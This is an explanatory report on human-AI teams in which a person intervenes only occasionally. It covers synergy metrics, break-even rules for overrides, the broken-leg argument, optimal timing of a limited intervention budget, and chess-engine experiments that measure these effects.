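# Human-AI collaboration in which the human intervenes only occasionally

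## What occasional intervention means and how its benefit is measured

In many human-AI teams, the AI makes nearly all the decisions and a person changes a few. For example, a chess player might let a computer program choose every move of a game but two. Roughly the same thing happens when a planner changes a computed sales forecast now and then, a judge occasionally departs from a risk score, or a programmer interrupts a software agent in the middle of a job. The basic question about any such team is whether those few changes lead to a better result than the AI would have achieved by itself.

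### Who decides and who steps in

An *intervention* is any act by which the occasional partner changes a decision or supplies input to it. An *override* is an intervention in which the person, unprompted, replaces the system's decision, as the chess player does. A *consultation* is an intervention that the system requests by handing over a case or asking a question. The *intervener* is the partner who steps in, and the *default decision-maker* is the one who decides otherwise. The *intervention budget* is the largest number or share of decisions in which the intervener may step in, which is two moves in the opening example.

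Overrides and consultations make different demands on attention. Robotics researchers encountered this difference in imitation learning, in which a robot learns from a person's corrections. They call the training "human-gated" if the person chooses when to take over, and "robot-gated" if the robot's software does. According to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), human-gated methods require the person to watch the screen throughout training. So a person allowed only two overrides may still have to follow all forty moves. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) describes a robot-gated method in which the robot works within a set limit on interventions and asks for help only when the situation is unfamiliar or it has low confidence of completing the task.

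Two other arrangements resemble occasional intervention, but in both a person decides on every case. In the first, the AI gives advice on each case and a person makes the decision. Most of the research is about this arrangement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. "Centaur" chess tournaments, in which a person picks each move with help from chess engines, also work this way. In the second, the AI proposes actions and a person must approve each one before it takes effect.

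In both of these, a person makes a decision in every case. With occasional intervention, the AI's decision stands unless the person overrides it. This limits the harm a person can do as well as the benefit, because someone with two overrides can directly spoil at most two moves, while someone who decides every case can spoil any of them. Results from advice experiments should therefore be applied to occasional overrides with some care.

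Any team of this kind has to decide whether to intervene, when, and with what. Whether to intervene depends on whether the intervener can improve on the default decision. Timing matters because a small improvement on move 12 may use up a chance to intervene that would have been worth far more on move 25. After rejecting a move, the intervener still has to find a good replacement, which is harder than recognizing that the original move is bad.

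Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, put this into symbols. Their study reverses the usual roles: a person playing chess is the default decision-maker and an AI, usually the stronger player, steps in. The notation works just as well the other way round. In a situation *s*, a *gating function* φ(*s*) gives the probability that the intervener steps in. An *override policy* π_I(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action *a* that the intervener might then choose. If π_H(*a*|*s*) describes what the default decision-maker would do, the team plays according to

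π(*a*|*s*) = π_I(*a*|*s*) with probability φ(*s*), and π_H(*a*|*s*) with probability 1 − φ(*s*).

The budget *B* caps the average of φ over the whole game, so *B* = 0.05 allows an intervention on one move in twenty. The task is to find the φ and π_I that give the best expected result within that cap. Setting φ to zero everywhere, so that the intervener never intervenes, is allowed and may be the right solution for a weak player paired with a strong machine.

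### Helping the person and helping the result

Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone on some measure, such as the share of correct diagnoses or the average score per game. P(A) is the performance of the AI alone and P(H+A) that of the two together. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, write the two standard measures like this:

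- Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is the team's gain over the person working alone, and synergy is its gain over whichever partner does better alone. Synergy is the harder test when that partner is the AI.

If a person scores 0.50 alone, an AI scores 0.80 alone, and the two score 0.74 as a team, augmentation is 0.74 − 0.50 = +0.24 and synergy is 0.74 − 0.80 = −0.06. The AI helped the person a good deal, but the team did worse than the AI alone. A press release could truthfully report the augmentation without mentioning the negative synergy.

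Real experiments show the same pattern. In the table below, the hotel and bird figures come from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, and the medical figures come from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026). All five tasks used advice on every case.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
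| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.69 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Classifying bird photographs | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.90 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Reading knee MRI scans | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Reading heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Finding spinal fractures on X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | +0.09 | +0.09 |

Augmentation is positive in every row. Synergy is positive only in the bird and spine rows, where the person alone was at least as good as the AI. The spinal result comes from only seven orthopaedists and twelve images, so its exact size is unreliable. The average pattern in the wider literature is roughly the same, as teams tend to do better than the unaided person but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

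The knee scans show how a team can perform worse than its own AI. Radiologists made a diagnosis alone, then saw a simulated AI's output before making a final decision. In 440 cases, they kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed. They were right in 202 of these cases and the AI was right in 238. *Override precision*, the share of overrides that improve on what the system would have done, was 46%. The overrides caused a net loss of 36 correct diagnoses, which explains most of the three-point shortfall.

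Campagner and colleagues prove that this holds beyond a single dataset, for yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is more accurate than the human and the team always keeps an answer that both share. Under these conditions, synergy is positive exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct.

Ciancarini and Pareschi also argue that once the AI's choices are much better than the person's, the person finds fewer of them to improve but can still spoil the good ones. They apply this argument to individual decisions, such as single moves, and think people may remain useful for setting objectives, choosing tools or handling exceptions.

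Augmentation is still the right measure for some purposes. Vaccaro and colleagues mention settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the aim is to teach the person something, an AI-alone score may not make sense. But augmentation cannot show that human input improved the outcome, because it leaves out how the AI would have scored alone. Suppose a study reports only that people scored 0.50 alone and 0.74 with the AI. If the AI alone would have scored 0.60, human input raised the score by 0.14. If it would have scored 0.74, human input made no difference to the score. If it would have scored 0.80, human input lowered the score by 0.06.

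Showing synergy requires testing the human alone, the AI alone, and the team on the same task with the same measure. Most studies leave one out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a test of the AI alone.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses "AI Synergy" to mean the gain over the person alone, which this report calls augmentation. It analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and reports a gain of 24 percentage points with the language model GPT-4o and 16 with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Adding 24 points to 55.5 puts the pair near 80%, which is only about eight or nine points better than GPT-4o, the better partner. This sum is rough because the 24 comes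 from a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. Llama alone got 39%, less than the average person, so the person was the better partner in that pairing and the two measures are the same.

Positive synergy does appear in some studies with a full set of baselines. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an average score of 0.5338 for people working with a language model on stock-ordering problems, against 0.4842 for the better of the two without the other, a gain of about 10%. However, people in the "human alone" condition had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm, and so did the language model. The gain therefore shows what the person and the language model add to each other when both already have the algorithm.

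Correspondence chess shows how hard it is to measure a human's contribution without a baseline in which the program plays without expert help. Opponents take days over each move, and the international federation's rules allow them to use chess programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error. In *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, several people thought that a strong human does add something to a program, pointing to long-range planning that programs miss. Another commenter replied that people continuing to play is only the tiniest evidence that they contribute to the game. One suggestion was to play Edwards's setup against "a completely untweaked engine being administered by a novice".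 The tournament can't provide that comparison because every player combines their own judgment with a program.

### What chess makes measurable

Two players, White and Black, take turns, and White moves first. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player's average result over many games is their *expected score*, so a player with an expected score of 0.6 averages six points per ten games.

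An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength. Only differences between ratings matter: if a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *D* points, the standard formula predicts an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Equal ratings give 0.50, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

A *chess engine* is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. The best-known is Stockfish, whose strength the user can turn down. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) describes its 1500 setting as equivalent to a human past the beginner stage, and its maximum of 3190 as stronger than the world champion. Stockfish also estimates the expected score from any position by projecting how 1,000 games would end from there. With *w* wins and *d* draws, the estimate is (*w* + 0.5*d*)/1000, so if it projects 400 wins and 300 draws for White, White's expected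 score is 0.55. Keren got better results after correcting these estimates using the actual outcomes of games, separately for each move number.

In a game, a researcher can measure the effect of a single decision. This is rarely possible elsewhere, since a hospital, for example, cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researcher picks a position, plays the default player's chosen move, and has the game played to its end many times. The researcher then returns to the same position, plays the intervener's move instead, and has the same players finish the game many times. The difference between the two average results is the value of that intervention.

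Keren used this idea to measure what a small budget of interventions can achieve. Two copies of Stockfish rated 1500 played each other, and a third, rated 3190, could replace up to two of White's moves. The helper was far stronger than the player it helped, whereas a person correcting a superior machine is weaker. With no interventions, White averaged 0.515, slightly over half because moving first is an advantage. Two interventions raised that average to 0.533 when made at random moments and to 0.822 when made at well-chosen ones, a gain about seventeen times as large.

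Timing probably also matters when the intervener is a weaker human, but the size of the gain does not carry over. A helper rated 3190 can nearly always find a move at least as good as the one it replaces, so a badly timed intervention wastes some of the budget but does little harm. A weaker player who overrides a strong engine at random will usually make the position worse.

Keren's result also shows that synergy is sometimes the wrong comparison. By the Elo formula, the strong engine would score above 0.99 against a 1500 opponent if it played every move. The team scored 0.822, so its synergy is strongly negative, even though the two interventions raised White's score by 0.307. Measuring the benefit of the interventions requires comparing the team with the default decision-maker alone. When a stronger AI is the default and a weaker human intervenes, this comparison gives the same number as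 synergy.

Chess grades have limits too. A good grade shows that a move was strong but, as Ciancarini and Pareschi stress, doesn't show how the player found it. The engine that grades the move can also be wrong. In an earlier game, Edwards reached a position where the engines of the time rated castling highest, a routine move that brings the king to safety, because it kept an extra pawn. By his account, castling would have led to an endgame that neither side could win. He moved a rook instead, an idea he had prepared before the game, and won. A researcher who graded that move with those engines would have recorded a mistake.

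## When a single override is worth making

Suppose a chess engine proposes a move that would give its side an expected score of 0.55, and its human partner prefers another move. The other move would raise the expected score to 0.65 if the person is right and cut it to 0.40 if the person is wrong. Since the override would either gain 0.10 or lose 0.15, the person has to be right 60% of the time to break even.

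### The break-even rule

The same arithmetic works for any override. Let *p* be the probability that the override improves the result, *g* the gain if it does, and *l* the loss if it makes the result worse. Let *c* be the cost of intervening, such as the time it takes, which the person pays either way. The expected value of the override is

*p*·*g* − (1 − *p*)·*l* − *c*,

and this is positive only when

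*p* > (*l* + *c*)/(*g* + *l*).

If gains and losses are equal and the burden of intervening, *c*, is zero, *p* has to exceed one half. This matches the condition for synergy that Campagner and colleagues proved for yes-or-no decisions. A larger *c* raises the threshold. With *g* = *l* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the person must be right more than 60% of the time. If *c* is as large as *g*, even an override that is certain to be right isn't worth making.

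The radiologists' overrides in the knee-scan experiment caused more mistakes than they corrected, but the two would balance out if each correction mattered about 1.2 times as much as each new mistake. Whether the overrides harmed patients overall would depend on which errors they fixed and which they caused, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that.

Medical researchers use a version of this rule to evaluate diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The break-even rule gives the same ratio, since with *c* = 0 a threshold of 0.2 means that *g* is four times *l*. This is useful because many people would find it easier to say at what risk they would act than to put numbers on *g*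 and *l*.

### From one override to thousands of decisions

A person who oversees a system sees a long stream of decisions, most of them sound. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the person overrides correctly, and *f* the share of its sound decisions that the person spoils. Let *c* now be the cost per case, which includes the cases that the person looks at and leaves alone. The person's average contribution per case is

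V = *e*·*h*·*g* − (1 − *e*)·*f*·*l* − *c*.

The first term counts the errors the person fixes, and the second counts the damage to sound decisions. An error the person misses or replaces with an equally bad one adds nothing to either term. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed an early criterion of this type for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. It combines the human's and the machine's rates of misses and false alarms with the benefit or harm of each outcome and the prior probability of a failure.

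For example, a person might correct 60% of errors and spoil 5% of sound decisions, with *g* = *l* = 1 and *c* = 0.

| System's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Sound decisions spoiled per 1,000 cases | Override precision | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 75% | +0.08 |
| 7.7% | 46 | 46 | 50% | about 0 |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 39% | −0.0175 |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 11% | −0.0435 |

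The person is equally skilled in every row. Override precision drops from 75% to 11% only because a better system leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to override by mistake. V reaches zero at an error rate of (*f*·*l* + *c*)/(*h*·*g* + *f*·*l*), which here is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%.

At an error rate of 1%, the person fixes six of the ten errors in 1,000 cases, so overriding does more harm than good if it spoils more than six of the 990 sound decisions, or about 0.6%. When the system is this accurate, leaving sound decisions alone matters more than catching more errors, because even someone who fixed all ten would still spoil about 50 sound decisions at the old rate.

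High stakes can reverse the answer. If the error rate stays at 1% but correcting an error does 20 times as much good as spoiling a decision does harm (*g* = 20), then V = 0.01 × 0.6 × 20 − 0.99 × 0.05, or about +0.07. Roughly nine out of ten overrides still make things worse, but the person's precision of 11% is now above the break-even precision, which has dropped to 1/21, or 4.8%. Someone who stops a software agent from deleting a database is in roughly this position. If the deletion was intended, the interruption wastes a few minutes, and if it wasn't, the interruption may save years of records. This argument only supports overrides aimed at high-stakes errors, not at minor choices such as the agent's variable names.

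The effort of examining cases can also cancel the benefit. In the example with *g* = 20, V falls to zero if examining each case is equivalent to a loss of 0.07, or 7% of the loss from a spoiled decision. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) studies this effort separately, using a model of a worker who checks an AI's drafts. Checking never spoils a good draft in this model, so its only drawback is the time it takes. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and that a missed one wastes 600 minutes later on. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If a missed error wasted just one hour, the cutoff would be 10%. An AI that gets 5% of its drafts wrong is therefore worth checking only in the first case.

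Using either cutoff requires knowing the error rate. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

### Why the person's accuracy changes too

The table probably overstates how well the person does, because it keeps *h* and *f* fixed while the system's error rate falls from 20% to 1%. A stronger system is likely to make fewer of the obvious mistakes that a person catches easily.

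*EduPanel* (2026) roughly measures both quantities. The study planted errors in the output of an AI that rates teaching videos, then asked experts whether they agreed with each output. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They flagged 55% of errors when the AI's rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. With *f* = 0.10 and equal gains and losses, lowering *h* from 0.55 to 0.29 raises the break-even error rate from about 15% to about 26%. Small errors also usually do less harm, so *g* would shrink along with *h*. The 44% figure is a generous estimate of *h*, because the experts often recognized a bad output without changing their own rating.

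*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical question-answering, though with another AI model as the checker. Stronger models tended to have fewer detectable errors, and the checker caught errors less often in longer answers. Length accounted for 35% to 43% of the raw gap between models. Strong models may therefore be hard to correct partly because there is more text to search.

People may also look less carefully once they trust a system. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Lijo tested the effect of trust on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The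 experiment had no human reviewers, but any reviewer that expects few errors has less reason to look for them.

Meanwhile, *f* may rise. A weak chess program that gives away a piece has usually blundered, but a strong one may have calculated a winning attack ten moves later, and a weaker player who "corrects" the move loses that attack. The more a system's ability exceeds the person's, the more of its good choices the person may be unable to tell from mistakes.

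Drivers of partly automated cars have the same problem. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver recalled taking the wheel and hearing from a passenger that the car "would have turned, but it looked scary". The driver pointed out that nobody could know, because the intervention had kept them from seeing what the car would do. A person can therefore override sound decisions for years without finding out.

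### How many overrides to make

A negative V means a person's overrides do harm on average. Some may still be excellent, and the person could keep those and drop the rest.

Suppose someone is considering overrides in five unrelated cases, each with *g* = *l* = 1 and *c* = 0.05. Their chances of being right are 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.30, so the break-even rule gives expected gains of +0.75, +0.35, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.45. Making only the first three overrides adds 1.15 in total, while making all five adds 0.65. Because 0.65 is still positive, a person who made all five could correctly report that their overrides help overall, even though two of them are expected to make matters worse.

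The person should therefore work down the ranked list and make every override with a positive expected gain. With a budget of two, they should make only the top two. The list should be ranked by expected gain, not by the chance of being right. An override with only a 30% chance of being right but a gain of 10 if right would go to the top of this list, with an expected gain of +2.25.

In many jobs the cases arrive one at a time, so nobody can sort them in advance. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a limited number of overrides. In each period two households need the same housing place. The default rule gives it to the more vulnerable one, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the other. The gain from an override is how much more the other household would benefit, or zero if it would benefit less. The best policy is to override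 only when this gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later. That value raises the threshold in the break-even rule, and it changes with the time and number of overrides left.

However, the caseworker in this model always sees the true gain before deciding, so an override never backfires. In the notation above, *p* is 1 for every override the caseworker would consider. The model isolates the effect of scarcity well, but a caseworker who sometimes misjudges households would need a higher threshold than it gives.

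### The broken leg

A person can confidently override a system that is usually right when they know a decisive fact that the system doesn't account for. The best-known version of this argument comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared statistical formulas with expert judgment. The formulas won or tied in nearly all of the twenty comparisons he collected, but Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. As Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* retells it, a formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. Then you learn that this person is in the hospital with a broken leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so its prediction is almost certainly wrong.

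The formula may be very accurate on average, but that average comes mostly from people who can walk. People immobilized in a hospital hardly ever go to the movies. The *p* in the break-even rule is the chance that the person overriding is right, given everything they know. Here it is close to 1, regardless of how accurate the formula is for everyone else.

A difference of opinion is a much weaker reason to override. Suppose a system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of questions. The person will be right and the system wrong on 4% of all questions, and the reverse will be true on 19%, so the person will be right in only about 17% of their disagreements. If the system improves to 99%, that share falls to about 4%. It is lower still if both learned from the same material and tend to make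 the same mistakes. Disagreement alone therefore becomes a weaker reason to override the system as it improves, but knowing that she has a broken leg remains just as good a reason until someone adds broken legs to the system's inputs.

Whether an override is worth making depends heavily on where the person's evidence comes from. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If the AI flags a patient, the chance of disease is still only 6.5%, so the default may reasonably be not to treat. If the doctor also finds signs of the disease in separate evidence, such as a bedside examination, the chance rises to 83%. But if the doctor has only looked at the same X-ray as the AI and read it the same way, the second opinion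 adds almost nothing, and the chance stays near 6.5%. A doctor who treats those two readings as independent would confidently override the default and usually be wrong.

Before overriding, a person should be able to name the fact they are relying on, and should check whether the system already has it and whether it would change the decision. If the system can accept new input, it may be better to supply the fact and let it decide again. This is still an intervention, but the person no longer has to work out a replacement decision alone.

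Chess offers few broken-leg cases, because the engine and the player work from the same position. But the player may know things that aren't on the board, for example that a draw is enough to win the tournament. Edwards's prepared rook move is a borderline case. He had no information about the position that the engine lacked, but analysis done before the game is better grounds for an override than a hunch during it.

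The broken-leg argument is also easy to abuse. Behavioral Scientist argues that people interfere too often, "seeing broken legs everywhere". A friend who looks a bit tired on Friday afternoon might skip the movie, but tiredness is much weaker evidence than a leg in a cast. Almost every case has some unusual detail that the system doesn't know about, and most of these details shouldn't change the decision.

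### Putting a value on what the person knows

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define a measure that makes this distinction precise. Let R(*D*) be the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could get from the AI's predictions *D* alone. Let R(*D* ∪ *V*) be the best average payoff from those predictions together with the person's information *V*. The value of the person's information is the difference:

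R(*D* ∪ *V*) − R(*D*).

Their example is whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. Switching from "leave it" to "take it" therefore gains *g* = 100 if it rains and loses *l* = 50 if it doesn't, so by the break-even rule the switch is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above one third.

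Suppose getting wet counts as a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 50. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, the default is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30. The person can look out of the window, which the forecasting system can't do. On one in five of these days they see black clouds, and the chance of rain is really 70%. On the other days it is 20%. Taking the umbrella only when there are black clouds cuts the average loss from 30 to 19, so looking is worth 11. But if the clouds only moved the chance between 28% and 32%, looking would be worth nothing. The person would still have correct information that the system lacks, but it would never change the decision.

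Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the correct answer. Radiologists' written reports contained useful information that was missing from the predictions of all five AI models they tested. The measure gives an upper limit on what the radiologists could add, since it assumes that someone combines the reports and predictions perfectly. In their analysis of deepfake detection, people fell far short of the upper limit. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's unaided judgments about 15%. The judgments people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions contained on their own.

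In Amin and colleagues' model, which covers squared error and similar measures, the benefit of combining two sources equals the value of the added information minus a penalty for misusing it. They add the AI's information to the person's, but the equation also holds when the person's is added to the AI's. An ideal decision-maker incurs no penalty, so the person's information can't make the result worse. Real people often count shared evidence twice, as the doctor with the X-ray did. If they keep doing so while the AI improves, the AI eventually does better alone. That threshold assumes a person combines both sources on every case, so it doesn't transfer directly to someone who steps in twice a year, although that person could also count evidence twice.

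Their equations also show that ordinary private information loses value as the system improves. If a person has a modest amount of evidence that the AI lacks entirely, adding it cuts the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.33 with a weak AI, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 with an AI nine times as precise. A broken leg is different because it overturns the system's evidence instead of being averaged in with it.

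The same idea helps decide what to ask in a consultation. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Should Humans Step In?* that a person's input is most valuable when it bears on the outcome and can't be predicted from the AI's own signal. In a test on existing reviews, asking about three well-chosen aspects out of ten gave predictions as good as asking about all ten did.

*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) presents the most serious challenge to the broken-leg argument. In its model, an algorithm sees the same large set of facts about everyone, while a human evaluator sees fewer facts but can choose the ones that matter for each person. The paper proves that the average benefit of this choice shrinks to zero as the number of possible facts grows, provided that nobody knows in advance which of the extra facts matter. When the goal is accuracy, the algorithm, which sees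 more facts, then does better. Under some mild conditions, an algorithm that sees 90% of the facts beats a human who sees 10% once there are at least 14 facts in total.

They compare a human alone with an algorithm alone, so the comparison doesn't rule out occasional human overrides. It also depends heavily on the assumption of ignorance. Everyone knows beforehand that a broken leg keeps people at home. Likewise, a doctor who knows that fasting changes what dizziness means can ask a dizzy patient about breakfast, and may have good reason to overrule a system that lacks this information. Collecting unusual details doesn't give a doctor reason to overrule the system if the doctor doesn't know what any of them mean.

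## Choosing the moments when interventions are limited

An override that passes the break-even test can still be a mistake if it uses up the budget, because the player gives up every later opportunity to intervene. The expected gain from waiting is the *opportunity cost* of intervening now. A player with one override left should use it only if the gain from doing so is at least as large as the opportunity cost.

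### One intervention and three opportunities

Mathematicians call this kind of choice an *optimal stopping* problem. Narayanan and colleagues point out that choosing when to make a single intervention in a game is an example. A small case shows how to solve one of these problems.

Suppose three opportunities will come up during a game, and the player can use only one. Each offers a gain between 0 and 0.4, with every value in that range equally likely and no connection between one gain and the next. The player sees the size of each gain when it arrives, has to take it or pass, and can't go back. The solution starts from the last opportunity and works backwards:

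- At the third opportunity there is nothing left to wait for, so the player takes whatever it offers. The average gain is 0.20.
- At the second, passing is worth 0.20, so the player should take any gain above that. Half of all gains are above 0.20, and those average 0.30. The value of reaching this point with the intervention unused is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25.
- At the first, passing is worth 0.25. Gains above 0.25 turn up 37.5% of the time and average 0.325, so the value of the whole game is 0.375 × 0.325 + 0.625 × 0.25, or about 0.278.

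The thresholds are therefore 0.25, 0.20 and 0, in that order. A player who intervened at a random moment would gain 0.20 on average, so using these thresholds raises the average gain by almost 40%, even with only three opportunities. Someone who could see all three gains in advance would average 0.30, only slightly more.

This is a scaled version of a problem that the mathematician Leo Moser published in 1956. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) gives Moser's formula for gains between 0 and 1. If E_t is the best expected gain with *t* opportunities left, then

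E_(t+1) = (1 + E_t²)/2.

Starting from E_1 = 0.5, the formula gives 0.625 and 0.695, and multiplying these by 0.4 gives the 0.25 and 0.278 above. With ten opportunities, the expected gain rises to 0.344, while intervening at a random moment still gives 0.20. When there are very many opportunities, the best rule stops about a third of the way through on average, as Gnedin (2026) notes in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*.

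Having more interventions lowers the threshold. If the player has two, passing on the first opportunity leaves both for the last two opportunities, for an expected gain of 0.40. Using one now leaves a single intervention for those two opportunities, for an expected gain of 0.25. Intervening now therefore reduces the expected later gain by 0.15, so the first threshold drops from 0.25 to 0.15. The total expected gain is 0.478. A third intervention lets the player use every opportunity and brings the total to 0.60. The first, second and third interventions thus add 0.278, 0.200 and 0.122, respectively.

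### A million games for each score

The best measurements of this effect come from research on cheating in chess. According to *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (Los Angeles Times, 2022), some high-level players would need a machine's advice on only a move or two at a critical moment to win. Keren set out to measure the value of such limited help as part of the effort to detect it.

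The players were the two copies of Stockfish rated 1500 described earlier, with a helper rated 3190 that could replace a few of White's moves. At reduced strength, Stockfish picks somewhat randomly among its candidate moves, so in a set of 100,000 games, almost every game had reached a different position by White's tenth move. Each score Keren reports is an average over a million games, with a standard error below 0.001.

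The helper needs an estimate of how much a better move would improve the final result between two weak players. It used Stockfish's expected scores, which Keren calibrated against real results by fitting a separate curve for each move number. The curves never fall, so among positions at the same move number, one with a better raw estimate never gets a worse corrected one.

He then tried several ways of choosing when to intervene. The simplest was to pick the moves at random.

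The second used fixed thresholds. Before each of White's moves, the helper sampled ten moves that the weak engine might play and ten of its own, and compared their average corrected estimates. If the average for its own moves was higher by at least T₁, it intervened with the best of them. It then needed a gap of at least T₂ to intervene again, and so on. To find the best thresholds, Keren had to run huge numbers of games with different values, which took over a month on a 32-core server for three interventions.

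The third method was a *Bellman rule*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which makes the same comparison as the stopping example. In position *s*, the helper intervenes when

U(*s*) ≥ V(*s*) + θ.

U(*s*) is the estimated gain in the final result if the helper plays one strong move now and the weak engines finish the game. V(*s*) is the expected gain from waiting for a better moment, and θ is a small margin that Keren tuned by trial and error. Unlike a fixed threshold, V(*s*) can change during the game. A statistical model trained on 100,000 games predicts V(*s*) from the move number and the recent evaluations.

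V(*s*) is probably somewhat too high, since the model learned to predict the largest gain that appeared later in each game, and a helper without foresight won't always get it. In the three-opportunity example, the same shortcut would set the first threshold at 0.267 instead of 0.25. The margin θ could be negative, so tuning it may have corrected some of the error.

With two interventions, the rule also takes into account what the second will be worth after the first. White's average scores were as follows.

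| Interventions allowed | Random moments | Fixed thresholds | Bellman rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

One random intervention by an engine stronger than the world champion did not improve a weak engine's score. Five random interventions raised it by 0.070, while a single intervention raised it by 0.141 when chosen by threshold and by 0.190 when chosen by the Bellman rule. Random interventions probably help little because, in most positions, the weak engine finds a decent move itself or no move changes the result much. Some of the stronger engine's best moves may also be wasted because the weak engine can't follow them up.

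Keren also tested a version of the one-intervention Bellman rule with partial hindsight. When the rule called for an intervention, the game split into two branches. In one the helper intervened immediately, and in the other it waited until the rule next called for an intervention. Counting only the better of the two final results gave an average of 0.743. Keren takes this as a sign that timing could still improve. However, some of the extra 0.038 must be luck, because even if both moments were equally good, the better of two uncertain results would be higher on average than either one alone.

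### Why each further intervention adds less

With fixed thresholds, the first four interventions added 0.141, 0.106, 0.076 and 0.069 to White's score. With the Bellman rule, the first two added 0.190 and 0.117. These are marginal values, before subtracting anything for the burden of intervening. If that burden were equivalent to 0.08 points per intervention, the fixed-threshold helper should stop at two.

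The stopping example suggests that returns decline partly because the first intervention goes to the best moment, leaving less valuable moments for later ones. In chess, returns also decline because no score can exceed 1. Without help, White's score is 0.485 below that maximum. The first intervention removes 29% of this shortfall, the second removes 31% of what is left, the third 32% and the fourth 43%. Later interventions thus remove at least as large a share of the remaining shortfall as the first does, and they add fewer points mainly because there are fewer left to gain. Returns might fall more slowly in a job without such a ceiling.

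The best thresholds rose as the helper used up its budget:

| Interventions allowed | Thresholds, in order of use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.141, 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.147, 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.154, 0.178, 0.199, 0.248 |

A helper with two interventions left can use one on a fairly good moment, because it will still have another if a better moment comes. Using the last one gives up every later opportunity. That is why the last threshold in each of the first three rows is close to 0.20, however many interventions the helper started with.

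In the row for four interventions, the first threshold is higher than it was with three, although a larger budget should make the helper less choosy at the start. This may be due to how Keren found these thresholds. Running real games would have taken too long, so he used a simulator that draws each move's evaluations from stored games and needs no chess engine. It finished in about eight hours, but an early intervention in the simulator doesn't change later positions. The score of 0.907 comes from real engine games played with these thresholds, and other thresholds might do slightly better. The loss is probably small, since the simulator's result for three interventions was 0.835, close to the 0.838 from the full search.

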